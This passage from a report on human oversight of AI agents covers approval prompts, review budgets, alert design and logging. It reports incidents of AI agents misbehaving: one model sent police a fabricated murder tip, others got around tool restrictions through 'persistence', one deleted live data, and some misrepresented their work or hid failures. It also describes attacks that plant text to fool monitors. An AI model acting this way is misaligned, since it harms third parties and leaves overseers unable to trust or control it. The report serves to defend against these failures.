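One of the better-supported remedies is to make people reach their own view first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) asked people which ingredient in a meal contributed the most carbohydrate. Some saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation. Others had to think for themselves, for instance by answering before the suggestion appeared. When the AI was wrong, the first group followed it 64% of the time and answered correctly 8% of the time. The second group followed it 48% of the time and answered correctly 27% of the time.

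People without AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forced thinking recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

Other experiments had similar results. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged the guilt of defendants from witness statements, and incorrect AI assessments reduced their accuracy more when they saw them before making their own judgment. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* found the same effect in a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, where judging first helped mainly when the AI was wrong.

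A variant shows the AI's opinion only when it contradicts the person's. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found that people who saw contradictory advice after answering kept their answer 84% of the time when they had been right and 41% of the time when they had been wrong. But overall accuracy was no better than when the advice was shown from the start.

A company that wants separate judgments from a person and an AI should keep each from seeing the other's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with doctors, the AI gave a second opinion after the doctor's. It had instructions to analyse the case on its own first, but its answers showed signs of the doctor's influence.

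None of these experiments involved approving an agent's tool calls, where the reviewer already sees the proposed action on the screen. A company could approximate the experiments' setup by having the reviewer list the records the task should change before seeing the agent's request, then comparing the list with the request. This is too slow for every command but reasonable before a deletion in a live system.

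### Making people stop and think

Other kinds of deliberate friction have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained errors. Before judging the work, participants either answered questions about the plan's assumptions, considered what would happen if a step changed, did both, or did neither.

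Participants asked about assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those asked "what if" questions, but neither group differed reliably from participants who were asked no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group with no questions. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, even though the group asked those questions accepted the most faulty work, so a company that chose safeguards based on what staff liked could easily pick the wrong one.

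*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another case in which three such interventions didn't reduce how much AI recommendations influenced 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

A clearer display can also give people false confidence in an agent's work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions a web-browsing agent had made. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but not meaningfully more often. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the false confidence is worrying in a tool meant for oversight.

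What a warning or approval prompt requires people to do probably matters more than how much it slows them down. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 people noticed that an attacker had compromised their agent, and concluded that warnings work best when they interrupt the work and are easy to check. The screen that Hossain and colleagues tested was easy to check, whereas an "Are you sure?" box interrupts users but gives them nothing to check.

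### Fewer and larger decisions

Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. People may well pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones, but these figures don't show that they do.

A user may reject a plan because of any one of its steps. If a plan had 16 steps and each had an independent 3% chance of drawing an objection, users would reject about 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶), even if they read plans no more carefully than single requests. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another design, and they lose little by doing so because the work hasn't started. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were harmful, or how many harmful plans users approved.

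Yan's study tested more directly whether people catch more when they get fewer prompts. For one group, a model approved eight of the harmless actions and left ten for the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, compared with 59.6% for those who decided on all 18 actions. Cutting the number of prompts by almost half did not visibly improve the blocking rate, although a session of a few minutes is too short for much fatigue to build up.

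There are still good reasons not to check everything. In workshops that Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. Agents that asked for confirmation only when they had finished were unpopular too, leaving seven of the eight people in an early part of *When Should Users Check?* (2025) dissatisfied.

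The main drawback of larger decisions is that they hide detail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the arguments of a later tool call. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do. At PocketOS, a plan to "fix the credential mismatch in the test environment" would have looked sensible, and the deletion would have come later, as one way of carrying it out. Someone reviewing a plan can judge whether the agent is attempting the right job, but something still has to check the individual actions that could do serious damage.

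## Choosing which actions wait for a person

People who are asked to approve too many actions stop reading the requests, but if they are asked about too few, only the automatic checks can stop an agent's worst mistakes. The choice depends on how many requests staff can properly review, so a company needs to work that out first.

### How much review a company can afford

Suppose a company runs 200 agents and each makes 300 tool calls a day, for a total of 60,000. If one review takes two minutes and a reviewer can spend five hours a day on reviews, the company needs:

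| Share of calls sent to a person | Requests per day | Review time per day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 20 hours | 4 |
| 10% | 6,000 | 200 hours | 40 |

Two minutes may be an overestimate. Participants who saw the better screen in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 33 seconds. That pace would cut the 20 hours to five and a half, but those participants still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. However, 300 calls is a low number for a day, since an agent taking 3.75 seconds per step makes that many in under 19 minutes.

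A share of about 1% is plausible if people review only irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude assigned those labels, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to reverse. Companies whose agents mostly write to customers would have a much higher share. In the OpenAI breakdown described earlier, 7.2% of actions would have needed approval, or 144 hours of review a day for this company.

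Hiring 40 reviewers might not make the company safer than hiring four. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that safety peaks well before every action goes to a person. As an invented example, suppose the riskiest 1% of calls include 70% of the dangerous ones, and fresh reviewers catch 60% of the dangerous calls they see. Reviewers then stop 42% of all dangerous calls. Sending them the riskiest 10% of calls might cover 90% of the dangerous ones, but if tired reviewers catch only 30% of those, they stop 27% of the total. The paper's result comes from a simulation, not from observing people, so it supports the existence of a peak but doesn't show where a given company's peak is.

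### Four questions for sorting actions

An approval request is worth making when a mistake would be costly and the reviewer has a real chance of spotting it. Four questions help to identify those cases:

1. **Can someone undo it?** The answer should cover the consequences as well as the action. An administrator can withdraw access to a folder in seconds, but that doesn't retrieve the files someone has already copied.
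2. **How much damage could it do?** This means the worst plausible result of this particular call, with these arguments, if the agent has misunderstood something.
3. **Does it affect someone outside the task?** GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user in Australia. It removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. The other customer had no chance to object.
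4. **Does the decision need knowledge the software lacks?** For example, a payment system may hold the invoice but have no record of whether the goods arrived.

The fourth question determines who should decide. If a company record contains the answer, a deterministic rule can check the record. If a particular person knows the answer, the request should go to that person. If no available reviewer knows more than the software, a permission prompt only adds delay, and the company should restrict or forbid the action instead.

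The questions combine into a short procedure. The software first refuses anything the policy forbids, because asking for approval would only let someone grant it by mistake. It then runs and logs actions whose mistakes would be minor or easy to undo and would affect nobody else. An action waits for a person if it could do serious damage that is hard to undo, or if it affects outsiders in a way they don't expect. When nobody can answer one of the questions, the company should assume the worst until someone finds out.

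Here is the procedure applied to eight actions:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Possible damage | Affects outsiders? | Knowledge the software lacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | Nothing to undo | Small | No | None | Run |
| Edit a draft with saved versions | Yes | Small | No | None | Run |
| Delete a test volume | No | Small | No | None, if the inventory is accurate | Run |
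| Send a booking confirmation | No | Small | Yes, but the customer expects it | None | Run, up to an hourly limit |
| Move a colleague's meeting | Yes | Small | Yes | Whether the new time suits them | Ask the colleague |
| Publish an internal report | Only until someone copies it | Large | Yes | Whether it is meant for the public | Ask the report's owner |
| Delete a production volume | Only with a separate backup | Very large | Yes | Whether anyone still needs it | Ask the data's owner, then delay |
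| Pay a supplier | Rarely | The size of the payment | Yes | Whether the goods arrived | Ask above a set amount |

Irreversibility alone is a poor reason to interrupt someone, since deleting a test volume is irreversible but harmless. Moving a meeting is easy to undo, but only the colleague involved knows whether the move causes a problem.

The results apply to individual calls, not whole tools. Reading a project file is harmless, but the same tool might also read a file of passwords, which isn't. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends combining the type of action and its target with context such as the time of day and how often the agent has made similar requests. Small actions can also add up to a large one, as when an agent assembles a client list by reading 12,000 customers' records one at a time.

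People who set thresholds without a budget tend to overuse "ask", as Yan's participants did. A company can avoid this by testing its proposed rules on a week of past tool calls and counting the requests they would generate.

### What official guidance recommends

In their May 2026 guidance on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend that a person approve high-impact actions before they run, such as system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also want companies to hold any request to delete logs until someone has reviewed it, because an agent could otherwise erase the evidence of its own mistakes. They recommend classifying actions by impact, reversibility and likelihood. The four questions above leave out likelihood because it is hard to estimate for a new agent, but it could justify relaxing a rule after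 months of clean records.

According to the agencies, system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. An agent that has misunderstood its task will probably also misjudge whether to ask about it, and planted text could persuade an agent not to ask. Agents' own questions are still a useful addition. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

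The agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Agents built on the same model may share the same blind spot, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this strictly would have few high-impact actions to approve, so the approval advice matters most to companies that already use agents for more than the agencies recommend.

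Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, gives more detail on how to run approvals. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), first issued in January and updated in May, recommends defined checkpoints for four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data
- irreversible actions, such as making a payment
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal
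- anything the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

IMDA wants approval requests to be short and to make the risk clear. Reviewers should be able to edit a complex plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it, and companies can require a written reason for high-risk decisions. IMDA also recommends regular audits of approvals, including how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take. A low rejection rate, like Claude Code's 97% approval rate, isn't enough to show that people are approving by reflex.

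One of the framework's examples is Dayos, a company that sells AI automation. Dayos scores each type of internal IT request by how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the last 10%, which include security changes and updates to live systems.

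Dayos puts "access requests" in the automated group because the company can reverse them. This is doubtful when the files are confidential, for the same reason as with the copied folder in the first question.

In Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, but permission to run a shell command can be permanent within a project. If a user has approved a command that fetches a web page and the agent later adds a second instruction to the end of it, CodeBuddy can prompt the user for approval again. AWS likewise advises limiting each standing approval to a specific command or resource, and never approving every future action of a given type.

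### Letting a model decide when to ask

Fixed rules work poorly when the same call is fine for one user and risky for another. Safety Sentry, the small, fast model discussed earlier, sorts each proposed action into execute, ask or refuse. To train it, Chen and colleagues ran agents on working copies of business software, including file-sharing and health-record systems, and recorded every tool call. They added examples from five public benchmarks, for a total of 9,203 records.

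Two language models labelled each record using a list of 14 patterns. Five of these call for a question: a missing detail such as a payment amount, unclear or second-hand authority, an irreversible high-impact action, an ambiguous target, and an unchecked assumption. The researchers settled disagreements between the two models and reviewed all the test records themselves. Training on this material raised a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52% to 91%.

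Safety Sentry gives a reason for each decision and, when it chooses "ask", a question for the reviewer. In one test, an agent proposes sharing a customer document through a public link with no password or expiry date. Safety Sentry asks the user about the link if their stored preferences require both. If the preferences allow public access to that document, it lets the same link through. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether its questions help people make better decisions.

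Its errors go in both directions:

| Error | Familiar systems | Email system not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ran an action it should have asked about | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| Asked about an action it should have run | 5.1% | 16.5% |

The second row is a problem at scale. If nearly all of the 60,000 daily calls are harmless and Safety Sentry sends 5.1% of them to a person, it generates about 3,000 unnecessary requests a day, or 100 hours of review. The number could be lower, because only 38% of the test actions should have been allowed to run, and many of those may have been harder to judge than everyday calls. A company could avoid most of these requests by letting plainly harmless calls, such as reading project files, skip the model. That would also save time, since the model's check takes 1.57 seconds per step, which adds almost eight minutes over an agent's 300 calls.

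The company can also adjust how readily the model asks. Leaving aside refusals, Safety Sentry compares the probabilities it gives to "execute" and "ask". For a password manager, the two errors were best balanced by running an action only if "execute" had at least 78% of the combined probability. For a system that tracks support requests, the threshold was 38%.

Some mistakes would occur at any reasonable setting. In one case, a user passed on a colleague's claim that the data protection officer had approved an administrator role. Second-hand authority should prompt a question, but Safety Sentry gave "execute" a probability of 89%. AWS advises against relying on a language model for this kind of sorting if the model reads the same untrusted material as the agent, and recommends using deterministic rules for the final decision. A company can combine the two approaches by having the rules always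 require approval for actions such as granting administrator rights, and letting the model add approval requests but never cancel them.

### Alternatives to a prompt for each action

A person can also control an agent's actions without approving them one at a time:

| Method | What the person decides | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a plan | Whether the agent is doing the right job | Long tasks with predictable steps | Harmful details may appear later |
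| Set a limit | The most an agent may spend, send or delete | Frequent, similar, small actions | Bad actions below the limit go through |
| Delay the action | Whether to cancel it | Deletions and messages that aren't urgent | Nobody may look in time |
| Require two approvers | Whether both agree | Rare actions that could do great harm | Twice the work |

Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* drafted plans with their agents partly to make later checking easier. The higher rejection rate for plans is weak evidence that people review them better. Software can make an approved plan more useful by enforcing it. If the plan names only the test environment, any call that touches a live system should trigger a new approval request. This would have caught the deletion at PocketOS if the agent's call had been forced to pass through an enforcement point.

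A spending limit caps the loss even if every other check fails. In IMDA's framework, the data privacy company Terminal 3 describes an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the authorised terms. The cap wouldn't stop a wrong payment that keeps the total under it. Agents also need a combined limit, because 200 agents that may each spend €1,000 a day can together spend €200,000 a day.

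Delays suit actions that are usually right but harmful when wrong. Railway, for example, holds deletions for 48 hours. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends related methods, such as having the agent prepare drafts or move files to a recycle bin. A delay protects the company only if someone hears about the action and has time to respond, so a one-hour hold at two in the morning offers little protection without a night shift.

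A second approver helps less than people might expect. If each approver independently catches 60% of dangerous actions, together they catch 84% (1 − 0.4²). If each is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6%, together they catch about 25%. They will catch fewer if the second approver sees that the first has agreed, so each should decide before seeing the other's answer.

Some products combine several of these methods. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

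### When nobody answers

Every approval request needs a time limit, or the agent may wait forever. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or applying a safe default, which is usually to block the action. IMDA also favours refusing by default when reviewers are unreachable, or when an agent tries something new that no approval rule covers. An unanswered request should never be treated as approved, because an attacker could then wait until no reviewer is available.

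The time limit should fit the action. A supplier's invoice due on Friday can wait until the afternoon, but a customer stranded at an airport can't. For urgent work, the company needs a second reviewer on duty or a harmless temporary step, such as holding a seat without paying for it. Meanwhile, the agent can carry on with work that doesn't depend on the reviewer's decision.

A late approval can also be out of date. In the earlier example, the volume was empty in March but held bookings by June. The software should recheck the facts just before the action runs and request approval again if they have changed.

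### How an overloaded queue shows

Suppose the four reviewers can handle 600 requests a day and the agents start sending 660. The backlog grows by 60 a day, and after ten working days each new request waits a full day for an answer. This kind of overload is easy to spot because the age of the oldest waiting request keeps rising.

Overload is harder to see when reviewers keep up by reading less. The queue stays short and approvals per hour rise, so a manager who watches only the backlog might think the team has become more efficient. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends also tracking how long reviewers spend on each request, how often they overrule the agent and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. If all three fall while approvals per hour rise, reviewers are probably approving requests without reading them.

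Both kinds of overload can occur at once. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani reports figures from the software analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median time to review a code change rose by 441.5%, and the number of changes accepted with no review rose by 31.3%. Osmani points out that nobody had decided to stop reviewing. Other changes in those teams' circumstances may explain part of the increases.

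*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. When requests exceed it, the company slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. Slowing the agents is the quickest of these to automate, and it keeps pressure off the reviewers, whose attention the approvals depend on. Raising the approval threshold would also shorten the queue, but that changes the policy, so the policy's owner should decide, not an overloaded reviewer.

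## Alerting people to AI events with the context they need

An approval request reaches a person because the company chose in advance to hold that kind of action. Anything else an agent or an employee does with AI reaches a person only if software picks it out of the record and alerts someone. An event goes through five steps before anyone acts on it:

| Step | What happens | What delays it |
|---|---|---|
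| Record | Software writes down the action | Programs that upload their logs in batches, and tools that nobody monitors |
| Link | Software connects the action to others in the same task | Systems that use different names for the same agent |
| Rank | Software estimates how urgent the event is | Searches that run only every hour or every night |
| Notify | A message goes to someone | The wrong recipient, or nobody on duty |
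| Decide | That person works out what to do | Missing facts that the person has to look up |

Suppose a company uploads its logs every 10 minutes and searches them every 30. On average, an event waits 5 minutes for the upload and 15 for the search. If the alert then sits in a queue for 20 minutes and the reviewer spends another 20 gathering facts, the total delay is an hour. Searching every minute would save about 15 minutes. Putting the facts in the alert might save as much time, and would also improve the decision.

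Alerts are useful for actions that software has already paused and for harm that grows unnoticed. No alert would have saved the data at PocketOS, because the deletion took nine seconds.

### A false tip that took 72 days to find

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was running a test in which it made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page had a police tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

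Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, buying things or sending anything destructive. They didn't bar it from filling in and submitting forms, according to the company's report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police nine days after that, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

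The company published its account on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits on the model's tool for fetching web pages.

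Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins into outside systems it had disclosed earlier. It attributed most cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task. The false tip fits that explanation less well, because the model seems to have invented the task and met no obstacle. Anthropic is changing its training, and it has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

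The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and said technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Police officials also met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

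Anthropic's logs contained the tip, but nothing flagged it in time. An alert triggered only by broken rules might have missed it anyway, since the instructions allowed forms. An alert for any message to an outside organisation would have been more likely to catch it.

The spam filter kept the tip from misleading a detective, but it also kept any officer from seeing it and asking who had sent it. Outsiders are often well placed to notice an agent's mistakes. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) counts user reports as an important signal for the people overseeing a system. A company can make such reports easier by having its agents identify themselves and give a contact address whenever they write to someone outside the company.

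### What to record about each action

A useful record lets someone who wasn't there reconstruct what happened. For the deletion rule, the record of one held action might look like this, with an invented agent and engineer:

| What to record | Example | Name in OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's identity | `repair-agent-3` | `gen_ai.agent.id` |
| The person it acts for | Priya, an engineer | `user.id` |
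| The request | "Fix the login error in the test environment" | `gen_ai.input.messages` |
| The tool | `delete_volume` | `gen_ai.tool.name` |
| The arguments | `customer-bookings-live` | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` |
| The data touched | Live bookings, according to the company's inventory | The company's own field |
| The policy decision and reason | Held: production data, no approval on file, rule version 12 | The company's own field |
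| The result | Not run | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` |

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its conventions for AI give these facts common names, so that products from different vendors can write to and read the same log. OpenTelemetry also gives all the steps of one task a shared identifier, so much of the linking can be done automatically. Without it, someone would have to match the agent's log to the database's log by time of day. The names have changed between versions, so a company should note which version each of its products uses.

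The easiest information to lose is whom the agent is acting for. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies give the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. Every log entry shows a trusted agent doing its usual work, which delays detection. If each entry had also shown whose request led to the payment, a reviewer could have seen that nobody had asked for it.

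The agencies advise companies to monitor everything an agent does, including its internal processes, and not just its inputs and outputs. In another of their examples, someone asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The request sounds routine, and the agent might truthfully reply that it has installed the patch. Only the record of its actions between the request and the reply would show that it deleted the evidence in the logs.

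Their list of things to watch includes:

- changes in an agent's identity or privileges
- users' prompts and the agent's tool calls
- what the agent reads from and writes to its memory
- its reasoning and decisions
- whether its current goal still matches the approved one.

They also recommend recording which information each tool retrieved, and running agents where they cannot write to the logs. The enforcement point or the target system should therefore write the logs, not the agent. In separate advice on agents for cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says monitoring may need to run throughout a task, with alerts for anomalous or unauthorised behaviour.

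### The privacy cost of recording prompts

A log this complete is intrusive because employees may type things into an AI tool that they would never send to the security team, such as a question about an illness or a draft complaint about their manager. The agencies also note that agent systems gather prompts, company documents and access keys in one place, which attracts attackers. A log that copies every prompt creates a second target. It may also break the customer-data rule if staff can read customer details there that they couldn't open in the original system.

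OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the text of prompts, tool arguments and results unless a company chooses to record them. Companies that use agents should record some of this text, because a reviewer can't judge a deletion without knowing which volume it targets or what the user asked for. A reasonable compromise is to record the basic facts of every action, but keep the text of a prompt only when an agent changed something or a check blocked something. The software should strip out passwords and tokens before saving anything. The company should record each time someone opens a stored prompt, and why, and tell staff in advance what it keeps and who can read it. Employment and privacy law may set tighter limits.

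Deciding how long to keep the text is harder. Deleting it after 30 days protects staff, but if Anthropic had done that with its test logs, it would have had nothing to find on 28 September. Those logs came from automated tests, though, and a company can keep records of unattended agents much longer than it keeps employees' conversations.

### Which events deserve an alert

Alerting someone about every blocked action takes a lot of reviewing time. In the earlier example of a company whose 200 agents make 60,000 tool calls a day, a check with auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4% would block about 240 harmless calls a day. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take eight hours, nearly all of it wasted. Most of these blocks should go in the log, where someone can study them later as a group.

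| Event | Log it | Alert someone |
|---|---|---|
| Denied actions | One denial, after which the agent takes a permitted route | Several in a row, or a denial followed by success at the same target another way |
| New privileges | A planned change with an approval on file | Any other gain in access |
| First use of a tool | A tool that only reads public material | A tool that can delete, pay, publish or write to outsiders |
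| Bulk data movement | A scheduled backup to its usual place | Far more data than usual, or a new destination |
| Changes to logs or permissions | Routine changes made by administrators | Any attempt by an agent, with the action held |
| Staff pasting customer data | One blocked paste, with an explanation shown to the employee | Repeated attempts, or a paste that got through |

Repeated denials deserve attention because they rarely happen by chance. If false blocks were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million attempts (0.004³). In practice they aren't, because an agent often retries nearly the same action. Three in a row therefore usually means the agent is stuck or looking for a way around the rule, and a person can help with either. A denial followed by success at the same target is more worrying, and matches the pattern Anthropic calls persistence. A company that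 counts only denials will miss this pattern, because the last action was allowed.

Detecting "far more data than usual" requires a baseline, a record of what the agent normally does. The agencies suggest triggering alerts and pauses with either fixed rules or baselines. Baselines adapt to each agent, but a new agent doesn't have one, and an agent that reads a few more records every day will slowly raise its own. A fixed cap alongside the baseline covers both cases.

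Companies should rank alerts by how fast the harm is growing as well as how large it could be. Suppose three alerts arrive together. One agent is waiting for permission to delete the live bookings, another published an internal report ten minutes ago, and a third gained administrator rights overnight but hasn't used them. The published report should come first, because more strangers could copy it the longer it stays public. The administrator rights come next, because the agent could use them at any moment. The deletion could do the most damage, but it can wait because the software is blocking it and will refuse it if nobody answers.

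### Too many alerts, and AI that sorts them

Security teams had more alerts than they could read long before AI agents. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million network alerts collected over four years at one security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, or at least one every 3.6 seconds on average. Most came from failed attacks or legitimate activity.

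These were raw network alerts from before most companies had agents, so they don't predict how many alerts a company's AI systems will produce. But agents can add to the load in the same way, since one agent repeating a mistake may trigger the same rule dozens of times in a few minutes. The simplest remedy is to group those events into a single alert for the whole task, which also lets the reviewer see whether 40 denials came from one task or from across the company.

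At larger volumes, people need software to filter what they see. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search covered about 481 million transcripts, the records of what models did in tests and training. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those, which would have taken a person about 153,000 hours at one minute each. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

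In the same episode, an earlier search that also relied on an AI agent had covered 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, including the one with the fourth incident, from January 2026. Staff discovered the gap in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. No one could have found the fourth incident by checking the search's results more carefully, because the search hadn't included that transcript.

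When an AI sorter wrongly ranks an event as unimportant, the mistake goes unnoticed because nobody looks at the events it set aside. Three precautions limit the damage. The sorter can reorder alerts but not delete them. Certain events, such as an agent's attempt to change its own permissions, always go to a person, however the sorter ranks them. Someone also regularly reads a random sample of the lowest-ranked events.

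Attackers also have reason to target the sorter. Ditz and colleagues, several of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argue that human oversight creates a new target for attack, including the data sent to the people doing the overseeing. An attacker might trigger thousands of harmless alerts to bury a real one. If the sorter reads text that an agent copied from an outside web page, the attacker could also plant a sentence on that page describing the event as a routine test.

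A company can alert a person immediately, without a review queue, to events it can define narrowly in advance. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. The classifier blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person straight away. This is much faster than searching old transcripts, but it covers only the dangers Anthropic already had in mind. In the Philadelphia test, Anthropic had meant the model to be on the internet, so its access would not have counted as unexpected.

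### One event, presented badly and well

Many alerts tell the reviewer only that a rule applied:

> **Policy violation**
> Agent: repair-agent-3
> Rule: DEL-04
> Severity: High

To act on this alert, the reviewer has to look up the rule, find the task, read the agent's steps and work out which database the volume holds. A busy reviewer may guess instead. The alert also leaves out whether the deletion has already happened, which the reviewer needs to know to decide how to respond.

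Here is the same event with the facts the decision needs:

> **An agent is waiting to delete the live customer bookings**
>
> **What Priya asked for:** "Fix the login error in the test environment."
>
> **What the agent tried to do:** Delete the volume `customer-bookings-live`.
>
> **What this would delete:** Every current booking and the backups stored on the same volume.
>
> **Can anyone undo it?** Only from a separate backup, last made on Tuesday.
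>
> **Why the software held it:** This is production data, and nobody has approved the deletion.
>
> **Time left:** 25 minutes. If nobody answers, the software will refuse the deletion.
>
> **What you can do:** Refuse, approve this deletion only, ask Priya, or pause the agent.

The reviewer can see within seconds that the request was about a test environment but the deletion involves live data. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people caught far more unsafe requests when the screen showed facts like these.

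A notice with a time limit should also show what happens by default when time runs out. A reviewer who sees only "25 minutes left" might rush to approve for fear of breaking something, even when waiting would be safe. If the action has already run, the notice should instead show when it ran and whether the damage is still spreading.

Every option on an alert has to work. A "pause" button that only sends a message to another team gives the reviewer a false sense of control. The alert also shouldn't spread the sensitive data that triggered it. If a salesperson pastes a client list into a chatbot, the alert can report "about 400 customer records" without copying the records into the security team's chat channel.

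Who gets the alert depends on the event. Priya knows what she meant, so she is the best person to ask about a misunderstanding. If an employee appears from the record to have used an agent to copy files they shouldn't have, the alert has to go to someone other than that employee.

### Checking the agent's account against the record

In the better notice, the request came from Priya's message, the tool and volume from the tool call, and the volume's status from the company's inventory. None of these facts came from the agent's description of its own work. If the agent had described the step as "removing an unused test volume", a notice that opened with that description would have been easy to read but would have led the reviewer to the wrong answer.

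An agent may give a false description without intending to deceive. For example, a model that mistakes a live volume for a test volume will describe it as a test volume. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents misrepresented their tools' output, gave reasoning that didn't reflect what had driven their actions, and wrote reports that concealed failures. Anthropic has also published case studies of agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. People will struggle to catch this from the text alone, because users mistake fluent writing for accuracy, according to evidence that Mitchell and colleagues also cite.

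The six agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs, and sending alerts when an agent's stated intentions don't match its behaviour. A simple version of these checks needs no AI. If the agent reports that it changed three files and the operating system's log shows it changed 40, software can flag the difference. If the agent reports that the tests passed, software can look for a record that they ran.

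The agent's explanation is still worth keeping, as long as the notice labels it as the agent's. It can show a reviewer where a misunderstanding began, and a mismatch between the explanation and the record may be the first sign of a problem. Such a comparison would have revealed a mismatch in the false tip in Philadelphia, which referred to a description of a suspect when the page the model had just read didn't contain one.

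## Stopping an AI agent and undoing what it did

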